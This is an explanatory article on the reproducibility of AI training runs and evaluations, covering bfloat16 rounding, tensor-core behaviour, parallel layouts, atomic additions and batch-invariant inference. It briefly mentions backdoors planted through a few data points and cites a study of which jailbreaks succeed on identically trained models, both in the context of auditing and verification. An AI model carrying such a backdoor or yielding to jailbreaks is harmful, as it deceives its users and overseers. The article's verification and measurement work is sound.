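# Can the safety-relevant outcome of an AI training run be reproduced bit for bit?

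## What it would mean to repeat a training run exactly

An AI language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed program that uses them to predict how text continues. Training sets the weights, and a training run is one complete execution of that process. Reproducing a run bit for bit means executing it again and getting weights that match the first set in every stored bit. In ordinary training, a second run with the same data, code and random seed usually ends with somewhat different weights, because computers round when they add numbers and large clusters do not always add them in the same order. Whether that matters for safety depends on whether someone is trying to repeat the weights, a test result, or the model's behavior.

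### From random numbers to a model

Before training, the developer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and sets the weights to random values. Training then repeats the same step on one batch of text after another. In each step, the model predicts every next token in the batch, a calculation called the forward pass. A single number, the loss, measures how poor those predictions were. The computer then works backwards through the model to calculate the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. An optimizer, the rule for updating the weights, combines the gradient with a running average of earlier gradients and adjusts every weight by a small amount.

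The number of steps varies widely between runs. Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, trained deliberately small models for 1,221 steps, each on 32 passages of 512 tokens, or about 20 million tokens in total. The billion-parameter models that Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) examine in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* were trained on 100 billion tokens (a parameter here means a weight). Each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so a discrepancy in the last digit at step 8 carries into step 9 and every step after it. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open-1B* that if other machines cannot reproduce even one operation in the chain, they cannot be used to check the run.

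Two things are random on purpose, the initial weights and the order of the data. A generator turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed gives the same sequence on the same kind of machine, but Donaghy and colleagues point out that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip produce three different sequences from one seed. The recipe is the data, code, model design and settings, without the random choices, and one recipe can have any number of runs. From time to time the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and usually of the optimizer's running averages, from which training can resume.

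Developers train models in stages. NVIDIA's *Pretrain Megatron Core Datasets with NeMo AutoModel* describes pretraining, in which a randomly initialized model learns to predict the next token across massive datasets and becomes a base model. Post-training then shapes how the base model behaves. Chang and colleagues first use supervised fine-tuning on example answers, some of which refuse harmful requests, and then direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of a better and a worse answer. Other developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model receives scores for the answers it produces. Pretraining and post-training each have their own seed, so "the same seed" can be ambiguous for a finished model.

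### Why the order of a sum matters

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds whatever does not fit. Much AI computation uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only seven binary digits after the leading one. Between 256 and 512, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 2 apart, so the format can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Under the usual rule, a result exactly halfway between two values rounds to the one whose last binary digit is zero, so 257 becomes 256. If each addition is rounded this way, the sum of 256, 1 and 1 is 256 when added from left to right, but 258 when the two 1s are added first.

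- (256 + 1) + 1: the first addition gives 257, which rounds to 256. The second addition does the same. The result is 256.
- 256 + (1 + 1): the two ones make 2, and 256 + 2 is 258, which the format can hold. The result is 258.

The grouping of a sum can change the result in bfloat16, though not in exact arithmetic. For example, a program that added 1 to 256 a thousand times in succession would still end with 256.

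In real training, kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations such as a matrix multiplication, commonly keep the running total in a wider format such as 32-bit floating point (FP32) and round to 16 bits only afterwards. This reduces rounding errors but does not eliminate them. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives two small examples. For 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0, changing the order of addition changes the last bit of the sum in bfloat16 but does not change the FP32 sum. For 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, it changes the result in both formats. A model contains long sums nearly everywhere: inside each matrix multiplication, in the steps that rescale intermediate values, and in the loss and the gradient.

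### Splitting the work

Training a large model takes more memory and speed than one processor has. NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core* includes a benchmark in which engineers trained a model of 462 billion parameters on 6,144 GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. Engineers divide such a job in several ways at once. Data parallelism gives each processor a copy of the model and a share of the batch, then adds the gradients together. Tensor parallelism splits single matrix multiplications across processors. Context parallelism splits a long text across processors. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers of the model on successive processors and passes the batch through in small portions, as on an assembly line. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks ("experts"), and expert parallelism places these experts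 on different processors.

The parallel layout is the whole arrangement, including how each processor divides its own sums internally. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of these divisions cut a long sum into partial sums, so a new layout moves the cuts and changes the reduction order, meaning the order and grouping of the additions. In the earlier example, the total is 256 if one processor holds 256 and 1 and a second holds the other 1, but 258 if the second holds both ones.

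### Repeatable on which machine?

Calling a computation "deterministic" or "reproducible" can mean three different things. Run-to-run determinism means the same machine, software and layout give identical bits each time. A repeatable order for each sum is enough to achieve this. Layout invariance means the bits stay the same when engineers split the work differently. Hardware invariance means they stay the same on a different type or make of processor. A repeatable order is not enough for this because, as Rhyner and colleagues note, chips from different makers round the intermediate results of low-precision arithmetic differently.

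A run can easily have run-to-run determinism without layout invariance. When Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with eight billion parameters, twice on two GPUs, the runs matched bit for bit. When they used four GPUs and changed nothing else, the loss curve was slightly different.

Most frameworks, the software libraries in which developers write training code, offer a "deterministic mode". Donaghy and colleagues emphasize that such a mode promises only run-to-run determinism, so the name can mislead. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for a widely used framework, states that identical results are not guaranteed across releases or platforms, even with identical seeds. PyTorch's deterministic setting substitutes repeatable algorithms where they exist and stops with an error where an operation has none. According to AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*,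 full determinism generally also requires the same number of GPUs, the same layout and the same library versions. AMD recommends its deterministic mode for debugging and validation but advises against it for production runs because it is slower.

Stronger guarantees of reproducibility tend to slow computation. NVIDIA lets programmers choose a level of reproducibility for the summing routine in one of its basic libraries. The fastest level adds in any order, the default gives the same bits each time on one GPU, and the strictest gives the same bits on different GPUs but takes 20 to 30% longer for large sums. Repeating a training run exactly requires every operation to be reproducible, not just this routine.

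Batch invariance also matters once a finished model is in use. It means that a request's result does not depend on how many others the server processes with it. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the reduction order for each request. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the lack of batch invariance is the primary reason nearly all online services give varying answers even when the model always picks its most likely token.

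### How alike two runs can be

Anyone comparing two runs also has to decide what counts as agreement. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a debugging system for training at the technology company ByteDance, ranks three kinds of agreement by strength. Behavioural agreement, the weakest, means that the accuracy or the loss curve stays statistically consistent between runs. Numerical agreement means that the numbers inside the two runs lie within some tolerance of each other. Bitwise agreement, the strongest, means that those numbers are identical in every bit.

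Checking for numerical agreement requires a tolerance, and nobody knows where to set it. Zhou and colleagues observe that a difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in a model's raw output scores but a sign of a serious bug when it appears in a normalization constant. The check flags harmless rounding differences if the tolerance is too tight and misses real faults if it is too loose. In one ByteDance run on about a thousand GPUs, a faulty kernel corrupted a few rows of a table of weights. When the loss first departed from that of a correct run, the gap was 0.00001, which many tolerances would have allowed. Experienced developers then spent five days on the problem without progress. A bitwise comparison needs no tolerance, and its first mismatch shows where to look, but two correct runs on different layouts will usually fail it.

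Xin's experiments show that training runs can meet one of these standards and fail another. Xin trained a small mixture-of-experts model of about 25 million parameters under nine layouts, with the same seed and the same data in the same order. Two runs with the same layout were bitwise identical. After eight steps, changing the layout had shifted the model's predictions about 25 million times less than changing the seed did, so the runs agreed numerically by almost any standard. By the end of training, the predictions differed about 80% as much as those of models with different seeds, and the most likely next token was the same in only 69% of cases. Yet the final loss ranged from 4.576 to 4.610 across the nine layouts, mostly within the range of 4.582 to 4.626 for new seeds.

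The layouts therefore made a large difference to individual predictions but none to the loss. The effect is probably not this large in every model. Xin's models are tiny, and a comparable model without experts, trained in FP32, drifted only 12% as far as a new seed would take it. But in other models too, an average can stay the same while many individual answers change, so a claim of "similar behaviour" needs to specify which behaviour and how it was measured.

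### Three questions inside one

A safety-relevant outcome is a measured behaviour, such as the share of harmful requests a model complies with. Measuring it requires running a test, because nobody can read it directly from the weights. Asking whether such an outcome can be reproduced bit for bit therefore involves three questions, and the evidence supports different answers to them.

Engineers want to be able to regenerate the same weights for debugging. *DeepSeek-V4 (2026)*, a technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, gives the example of a sudden spike in the loss, whose numerical cause is easier to find when training is deterministic. An engineer usually has the original machines and can keep the layout fixed, so run-to-run determinism may be enough. An auditor who wants to know whether a released model came from the declared recipe will rarely have machines that match the developer's.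 Donaghy and colleagues, who built Open-1B so that outsiders could replay its training steps, argue that approximate checks are too weak for this purpose because a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. On that view, the auditor also needs hardware invariance.

A model can get different results on the same evaluation even when its weights are identical to the last bit. Yuan and colleagues ran unchanged models on two types of GPU, with two GPU counts and three batch sizes. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations in bfloat16, although the model always picked its most likely token. In FP32 the variation disappeared. An auditor who reruns a developer's safety test needs to know how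 much of a discrepancy comes from the test setup. Firms in regulated fields need to know this too. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) lists finance, healthcare and law as industries that must be able to replay a model's exact response.

Whether the same recipe yields the same safety behaviour is mostly a researcher's question. Someone who claims that a dataset makes models safer is making a claim about the recipe, but the evidence often comes from a single run. Chang and colleagues tested how well results from one run carry over to another by measuring which jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, worked on which models. Two models differing only in their post-training seed had nearly the same weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.985. For models from different pretraining seeds, the correlation was 0.814. It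 rose only to 0.844 when the researchers repeated pretraining with the original seed, so fixing the seed recovered little of the original model's particular pattern of weaknesses.

Regenerating the weights exactly would produce the same model with the same weak spots every time, so the researcher still could not separate the effects of the recipe from what happened in that one run. That requires several runs that differ.

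## Why the same computation can give different bits

A chip that adds the same two numbers always rounds the sum to the same bits. Two runs therefore differ only if something changes the numbers, the order of the additions or the rounding rule. A few such changes can happen between two launches of the same job on the same machine, but most happen only when someone changes the configuration, meaning the chip, the software version, the batch size or the parallel layout. An engineer can undo a configuration change by restoring the old settings, but removing variation between identical launches usually requires changing the code.

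### One dot product, two answers

Numerical analysts model a single rounded addition like this:

fl(a + b) = (a + b)(1 + d), where |d| ≤ u

Here fl(a + b) is the stored result, d is the relative error of the addition, and u is the maximum size of d. For bfloat16, u is 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4%. For FP32 it is 2⁻²⁴, 65,536 times smaller. Rhyner and colleagues point out that d depends on how far the exact sum is from the nearest number the format can hold. Regrouping a sum changes the intermediate totals and therefore the errors.

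Matrix multiplications consist of many dot products, each of which multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds the products. One example is the dot product of (16, 1, 1, −16) and (16, 1, 1, 15), with every sum rounded to bfloat16. The products are 256, 1, 1 and −240, and their exact total is 18.

- One processor adds all four from left to right. 256 + 1 rounds to 256, with d = −1/257, and adding the next 1 does the same. Then 256 − 240 gives 16.
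- Two processors take two products each. One gets 256 + 1, which rounds to 256. The other gets 1 − 240 = −239, which bfloat16 can hold. Together they make 17.

Each rounding was off by at most 0.4%, but the result of 16 is 11% below the true answer. The error is small compared with 256, but it remains after most of the 256 cancels. Gradients are prone to this because they are sums of positive and negative contributions from many tokens.

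### Inside the chip

Matrix units (tensor cores on NVIDIA chips, matrix cores on AMD chips) do most of the arithmetic in training. They multiply small blocks of numbers and add the products to a running total. Ordinary processor arithmetic follows the IEEE 754 standard, which prescribes the rounded result of every addition. Matrix units do not follow it, and their makers document little about how they work internally. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's programming manual: "The accumulation order, rounding, and handling of subnormal inputs is unspecified."

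Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) recovered the rules by experiment in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*. They chose inputs for which two plausible designs would give different last bits, built a software model from the results, and revised it until it matched the hardware on large sets of random inputs. A tensor core takes a group of products, usually along with the running total, and lines up their binary digits with those of the largest. It cuts off whatever falls beyond a fixed position and adds the rest in a single step. The additions inside a group therefore have no order, but the group size and the cut-off depend on the chip. With 16-bit inputs, the V100 adds 4 products at a time and keeps 23 binary digits after the point, the A100 adds 8 and keeps 24, and the H100 and B200 add 16 and keep 25. *Hawkeye* (2026) reconstructs the same kind of pipeline for the A100's generation.

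One extra digit can change a result. If a group contains 1, 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²⁴, the V100 cuts off both small terms and returns 1. The A100 keeps them, and their sum, 2⁻²³, raises the result to the next FP32 number above 1. The factors of a product can also change the result. When Khattak and Mikaitis added 2⁻²³ twice to 2.25 on the V100, it kept the small terms if the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5, but not if it came from 1 × 2.25.

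AMD's chips differ from NVIDIA's and from one another. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, found that with 16-bit inputs the MI100 adds each group exactly and rounds once, while the later MI200 series adds in pairs and rounds after every addition. In 16-bit calculations, the MI200 series also replaces subnormal numbers, which are too small for a format's normal range, with zero, while most chips store them with fewer digits. In the 16-bit format fp16, subnormal numbers begin below about 0.00006, and small gradients can fall that low. The MI300 series cuts off digits much as NVIDIA's chips do, but it adds the running total separately and rounds the final result to the nearest value, while NVIDIA's chips truncate FP32 results.

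Outside the matrix units, a compiler can merge a multiplication and the addition after it into one instruction, a fused multiply-add, which rounds once instead of twice. In bfloat16, 17 × 17 − 288 gives 1 when the two steps are fused. When they are separate, the product, 289, is rounded to 288 before the subtraction, and the result is 0. Which result the program gives depends on the compiler and its settings, so it does not change once the program is compiled.

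The IEEE 754 standard does not prescribe exact results for exponentials, which attention uses constantly. NVIDIA's chips approximate them with built-in lookup tables that vary by architecture. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that such approximations repeat exactly but can differ from the correctly rounded value by two units in the last digit. Some other functions give different results on different makers' chips. *Testing GPU Numerics* (2024) traced one mismatch between NVIDIA and AMD chips, found with compiler optimization off, to a function that calculates remainders. Only one of ten random inputs triggered the mismatch, but a loop in the program then magnified it.

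None of these differences arises between identical runs. Cankaya even got identical bits from A100 cards at two cloud providers, although the cards used different connectors.

### Inside a kernel

A dot product in a language model can have thousands of products, but a matrix unit adds only a few at a time, and the kernel determines how the partial sums are combined. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng et al., 2026) describes each output as a tree whose leaves are the inputs and whose internal nodes are additions. Swapping the two sides of an addition doesn't change the result, because a + b equals b + a even after rounding, but any other change to the tree can alter the bits. On a GPU, each thread adds the values it holds, the threads in a small group combine their totals, and then the groups combine theirs. Changing the number of threads, or how many values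 each one holds, can therefore change the tree.

Many settings affect only speed. In an ordinary matrix multiplication, the size of the output tile that each part of the chip handles doesn't change the result, because every output element has its own running total. How far ahead the kernel loads data doesn't change it either. Split-K does change the result, because it cuts a long dot product into pieces that several parts of the chip sum separately at the same time, and then adds the partial totals. The bits depend on where the cuts fall and on the number format of the partial totals.

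NVIDIA's main matrix library, cuBLAS, is closed-source, so Yang and colleagues devised a test to find where it splits a sum. They filled a row of 576 products with zeros, except for a tiny number at the start and a pair, 1,024 and −1,024, further along. Rounding erases the tiny number if 1,024 is added to a total that contains it, making the final answer zero, but the tiny number remains in the answer if the pair cancels inside another piece. As they moved the pair along the row, the answer stayed at zero until position 192. It returned to zero at position 383, where the pair straddled the next split. The library had divided the row into three pieces of 192.

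Using experiments like this, they wrote open kernels that copy cuBLAS's arithmetic. On NVIDIA's GB300, the copies matched the library bit for bit on all but 60 of 110,813 random matrix shapes. In those 60 cases cuBLAS was wrong because it left out the last few products. For example, it can return 8,640 when adding 8,648 products of 1 × 1. That error is under 0.1%, less than the possible rounding error in a single bfloat16 number, so a test that allows small differences could easily miss it.

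For each token, attention calculates a weighted average over other tokens, with weights that are exponentials of scores. To save memory, the kernel works through those tokens in blocks. It keeps a running maximum of the scores, a running sum of the weights and a running output, and at each new block it rescales the sum and the output to the current maximum. The rescaling would cancel out in exact arithmetic, but on a chip it adds a rounding at every block. The bits of the result therefore depend on the block width, since 4,096 tokens incur 64 such roundings in blocks of 64 but only 32 in blocks of 128.

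An autotuner, a program that times many versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, often chooses these settings. On the GB300, Yang and colleagues found that all 6,304 versions of one matrix multiplication gave the same bits, but 2,720 versions of an attention kernel gave 266 different results. Timings fluctuate, so the autotuner can pick different versions in two launches of the same job, even if each version is repeatable. An engineer can prevent this by saving the choice from the first launch and reusing it.

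Alternatively, the autotuner can search only among versions that give the same bits. Yang and colleagues wrote a checker that reads the compiled code and groups equivalent versions. Over 51,152 compiled configurations, it never grouped two that gave different bits. But it sorted the attention versions into 2,655 groups when 266 would have been enough, which leaves an autotuner few versions to choose from within each group.

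Library updates can also change the bits. NVIDIA guarantees that cuBLAS gives the same bits on every run as long as the toolkit version, the chip architecture and the number of processing units on the chip stay the same, according to a passage quoted in a thread on its developer forum, *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*. NVIDIA also warns that the same matrix routine with the same inputs may give different bits if the thread count or the arrangement in memory changes. Cankaya measured shifts of 1 to 5% in a model's internal values after major library updates. A driver update can also change the bits, because the driver sometimes translates a kernel into machine code only when the program loads.

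### Additions in order of arrival

An atomic addition lets many threads add to the same place in memory without overwriting one another's contributions, which are added in the order they arrive. Cankaya lists memory delays, cache contents, clock speed and chip temperature as factors that affect their timing. These vary from one launch to the next, so a kernel with atomic additions can give different bits on the same machine with the same settings.

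In language-model training, such additions are common in the backward pass of attention. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the attention kernel divides the tokens being attended to among the chip's processing units. Two of the three gradients it needs can stay inside one unit. Every unit contributes to the third, the gradient for the queries, and by default the units add their contributions atomically. FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, has a deterministic mode in which the units add them in a fixed order. This mode reduces the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9%.

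Much of that loss comes from units standing idle. If they all start on the same block of queries, they have to wait their turn to add their results. Qiang and colleagues had each unit start on a different block, so that units seldom wait for each other, and made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times faster. DeepSeek-V4's developers instead gave each unit its own buffer and added the buffers in a fixed order afterwards. Other operations can be made repeatable with little slowdown. Normalization and the forward pass of attention usually add within a single unit, and large training batches keep a chip busy without split-K.

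In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues tested whether the variation from atomic additions follows a bell curve by repeatedly summing arrays of a million numbers. The errors followed a bell curve when the program used atomic additions only to combine subtotals, but not when it added every number atomically. An auditor who sets a threshold by assuming Gaussian noise could therefore get it wrong. Results can also vary on a CPU, where ten trials of a parallel sum gave five different answers, which differed in the last two of seventeen digits. All ten trials agreed when the order of addition was fixed.

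Cankaya found no other source of variation between identical runs of finished models, and found this one only in kernels for certain compressed models. Training is more exposed to it because of the backward pass.

### Across a cluster

Splitting work between chips changes the bits only if it splits a sum. Tensor parallelism does this when several GPUs share one dot product, because each holds a partial total, but not when each GPU calculates different outputs in full. Data parallelism splits the gradient sum, and working through each GPU's share in smaller portions splits it again. Context parallelism splits attention's sum over tokens. Pipeline parallelism leaves the sums whole, and Cankaya got the same bits from a Mistral model on one, two and four GPUs, but that test used a finished model. In training, an engineer who lengthens the pipeline may also cut the batch into more portions, which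 regroups the gradient sum.

At very low precision, a new layout can change the terms of a sum as well as their order. In MXFP4, a 4-bit format, each block of 32 neighbouring numbers shares one scale, which depends on the largest of them. Rhyner and colleagues note that if each GPU forms these blocks from its own part of a matrix, a new layout gives some numbers different neighbours. This can change their scale and therefore their rounded values.

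Once the GPUs have their partial totals, a collective operation combines them. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA's communication library does this. In a ring, each GPU adds its share and passes the total to its neighbour, which for four GPUs gives ((g₁ + g₂) + g₃) + g₄. A tree combines branches first, for example (g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄). Unless the user specifies a method, the library chooses one at run time based on the message size, the type of GPU and the connections between machines. These factors stay the same on an unchanged cluster, so the order should repeat. A job that restarts on other machines after a failure may get a different order, even if nobody has changed a setting.

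Most of these differences are tiny when they first appear. Mixture-of-experts models can enlarge them immediately, because the router sends each token to the experts with the highest scores. If the last expert chosen and the first one rejected have nearly equal scores, a change in the final digit can swap them, so a different sub-network processes the token. Close scores are common. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined two models that use eight experts per token, one with 64 experts and one with 128. The median gap between the eighth- and ninth-highest scores was between 0.047 and 0.078. The routers work in bfloat16, in which neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so for scores of that size one rounding step can close a typical gap.

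The same study measured how much routing mattered by compressing the models' weights and then forcing the compressed models to use the original expert choices. Routing accounted for 7 to 15% of the changes in the predicted next token with 4-bit weights, and 48 to 66% with 8-bit weights, where the errors were smaller. Exact ties between experts may explain part of that rise. The study did not test reordering a sum, which is a much smaller disturbance than either kind of compression, but the trend suggests that routing could matter a great deal in that case too. Routing is probably one reason why Xin's small mixture-of-experts model drifted so far when only the layout changed.

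Developers can also record which experts process each token and reuse those choices. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) does this in reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another trains on them. Without reusing the choices, the two programs can send the same token to different experts.

### Outside the arithmetic

Some differences come from randomness rather than rounding. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) lists random seeds, data shuffling, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. Fixing the seed makes shuffling and dropout repeatable on one machine, but not on a different type of chip. A random number generator built from integer operations avoids this problem if every chip runs the same generator, because integer arithmetic does not round.

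The order of the data can depend on the number of workers. Suppose eight workers each take every eighth document and shuffle their own share. With sixteen workers the shares are different, so different documents end up together in a batch, even with the same seed. Shuffling the whole dataset once and then dividing each batch among the workers prevents this.

Stochastic rounding deliberately rounds a number up or down at random, with the nearer representable value more likely. In bfloat16, 257 would become 256 half the time and 258 the other half, so small updates are preserved on average instead of always being rounded away. With a fixed seed, the choices repeat on the same machine, but a new layout can assign the random numbers to different weights unless the program derives each number from the weight's position and the training step.

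*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports that the US Software Engineering Institute thinks people often overstate the nondeterminism of machine learning. The Institute argues that once seeds and parallel execution are carefully controlled, the remaining problems are well-understood engineering ones. The evidence supports this for one machine with fixed software, because every source of variation between identical runs described here has a known remedy, though some remedies slow training. Getting the same bits on another manufacturer's chip is harder.

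### Why a fixed order is not enough across vendors

On one type of chip, doing the operations in a fixed order reproduces every error d, and therefore the same total, on each run. The total may still be wrong, as 16 was in the dot product above.

The same additions can produce different rounding errors on another type of chip, and software cannot always impose the same order of addition. An H100 adds 16 products in one step, while an A100 adds them in two groups of 8, and no setting makes the H100 do the same. Khattak and colleagues conclude that matching results across devices "cannot be achieved by software control". Rhyner and colleagues make a similar objection to Verde, a verification system whose operator library, RepOps, fixes the order of operations and relies on every chip rounding alike. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary FP32 arithmetic under IEEE 754, but a program restricted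 to that arithmetic can't use the matrix units and so gives up much of the chip's speed.

Exact summation avoids the problem, because an exact sum has only one value. If the running total has enough digits to hold every intermediate result, d is zero at each addition. The four products in the example then add up to 18 in any order, on any number of processors, and a single rounding at the end gives the same bits everywhere. But the running total needs many digits. According to Yang and colleagues, a total that can hold any sum of 64-bit numbers needs 2,098 bits, and one for dot products needs 4,288.

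Exact addition is much easier with narrower numbers. CertiSum relies on ordinary hardware often being able to add products of 4-bit numbers without rounding. Khattak and colleagues' conclusion therefore applies when the inputs force the chip to round, which software can sometimes prevent. NVIDIA's own summing routine uses a method that takes less computation. It sorts the numbers into three ranges by size and combines them in a fixed structure that does not depend on the GPU. None of these methods helps with exponentials, for which every chip has to run the same approximation.

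| Source of difference | When the bits can change | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix-unit grouping, rounding and subnormals | New chip generation or maker | Same type of chip, or exact summation |
| Fused multiply-add | New compiler or compiler settings | Keep the compiled code, or specify where to fuse |
| Exponentials and similar functions | New chip or maths library | The same software approximation everywhere |
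| Thread arrangement and split-K | New matrix shape, batch size or library version | Fixed cuts and a fixed library version |
| Attention block width | New kernel settings | Fixed block width |
| Autotuned kernel choice | Between identical runs, if timings change the winner | Save the choice, or search only among equivalent versions |
| Atomic additions | Between identical runs | Add in a fixed order, or use separate buffers |
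| Data, tensor and context parallelism | New layout, when it splits a sum | Same layout, or exact merging of partial sums |
| Collective operations | New GPU count, network or message size | Fixed method and cluster, or exact merging |
| Expert routing | Whenever an earlier difference reaches a close score | Remove the earlier difference, or reuse recorded choices |
| Random number generators | New seed or type of device | Fixed seed and one integer-based generator |
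| Data order | New seed or number of workers | One shuffled list for the whole cluster |
| Stochastic rounding | New seed, device or layout | Random numbers tied to weight and step |

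## Does a fixed model give the same evaluation result twice

The weights no longer change after training, so two evaluations of the same model can differ only because of how the model runs or how someone scores its answers. Some variation is deliberate. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the program always takes the most likely token, so a prompt would get the same answer every time in exact arithmetic. On real hardware it often doesn't, because rounding shifts the probabilities slightly.

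### A thousand identical requests

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

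The same request can get different bits at a busy moment than at a quiet one, because the batch size changes with the load and alters the order in which the request's numbers are added. Users can neither see nor control this load. Many people had blamed GPU threads that finish in an unpredictable order, but that order would matter only if the threads used atomic additions, and the forward pass of a typical language model contains none. The content of other people's requests seems not to matter either. When Cankaya changed the text of neighbouring requests and kept the batch the same size, the results never changed.

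To make the kernels batch-invariant, the lab rewrote normalization, matrix multiplication and attention so that they always add each token's numbers in the same order. For matrix multiplication, it used one kernel configuration for every shape. Attention was harder, because a long text must be split into pieces to keep the whole chip busy, and the usual method sets the number of pieces according to how much of the chip is idle. The lab fixed the size of the pieces instead, so a text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, regardless of what else the server is processing.

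One changed token is usually enough to change the rest of an answer, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under a realistic load. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens.

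### Changing the hardware

Yuan and colleagues tested twelve combinations of hardware and batch size to imitate an outside evaluator with different or fewer GPUs. They ran four models of seven or eight billion parameters, two of which write out long reasoning before they answer. The standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in bfloat16 came from one of these reasoning models, on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest. On the same problems, it was 4.60 points for the other reasoning model and less than 2 points for the two non-reasoning models. On a larger set of mathematics problems, it was between 0.8 and 1.6 points for all four.

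The small contest exaggerates the problem because each answer is worth 3.3 points. But reasoning models are also more susceptible to it, because they write more tokens and their two most likely next tokens often have nearly equal probabilities. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, both were at about 46.65%, with "have" very slightly ahead, so the model wrote "have" instead. The reasoning models' answers also varied in length, with an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens per contest problem.

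For one reasoning model on the larger problem set, running everything in FP32 reduced the share of problems with any difference in the output text from over 90% to 2.2%. It also doubled memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of problems diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32.

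LayerCast makes the rounding errors much smaller but doesn't fix the order of the sums, which depends on each GPU's library. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* compares it with a newer system, ReproFuse, on three types of NVIDIA GPU. In ordinary bfloat16, the generated text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test. LayerCast reduced this to 0.51% or less. ReproFuse also fixes the order of the sums in the linear layers, where the model multiplies by its weights, and avoids the matrix units, which round differently across GPU generations.

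The linear layers then gave identical bits on all three GPUs. Only one problem in the evaluation still got different text, because ReproFuse does not control the order of sums inside attention. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, but this does not mean that it is faster than ordinary bfloat16.

### When a small shift changes a token

At temperature 0, rounding changes a token only if it moves the gap between the top two candidates' scores by more than the gap itself. The ReproFuse study measured this gap at 2.6 million positions, as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Most gaps were large, but about 1% were below 0.1. For small values, the share of gaps below x was roughly ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17 depending on the model. This gives a rough estimate of how often answers diverge:

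p ≈ ½ρs

P(answers differ) = 1 − (1 − p)^L

Here s is the typical shift in the gap between two GPUs, p is the chance that a given token flips, and L is the number of tokens. The formula includes a factor of one half because only a shift towards the second candidate can change the choice. With bfloat16's median shift of 0.063 and a ρ of 0.1, p is about 0.003, so a 1,000-token answer has a 96% chance of diverging. With LayerCast's median shift of 0.000018 between two of the GPUs, the same calculation gives a chance of about 0.09%. Using a single median shift is crude, but the study's fuller version of this calculation typically gave rates about 1.5 times the measured ones.

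Because p is proportional to s, ten times less noise gives about ten times fewer flips, but only exact agreement eliminates them. Higher precision is therefore enough if occasional mismatches are tolerable, but treating any mismatch as evidence of cheating requires exact agreement.

Above temperature 0, rounding can change which token is sampled even when the most likely token stays the same, because it changes the token probabilities. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt 50 times alongside other prompts and compared these probabilities. They used four models, three types of NVIDIA GPU and one Huawei chip. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between runs, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly varied at all.

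Rounding affects a model's output probabilities most when the leading candidates for the next token are about equally likely. If there are two candidates and the first scores g higher than the second, the first has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), and a small change δ in the gap changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. That is 0.25δ when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01δ when p is 0.99. In a safety test, the candidates could be this close at the point where the response starts either to refuse or to comply.

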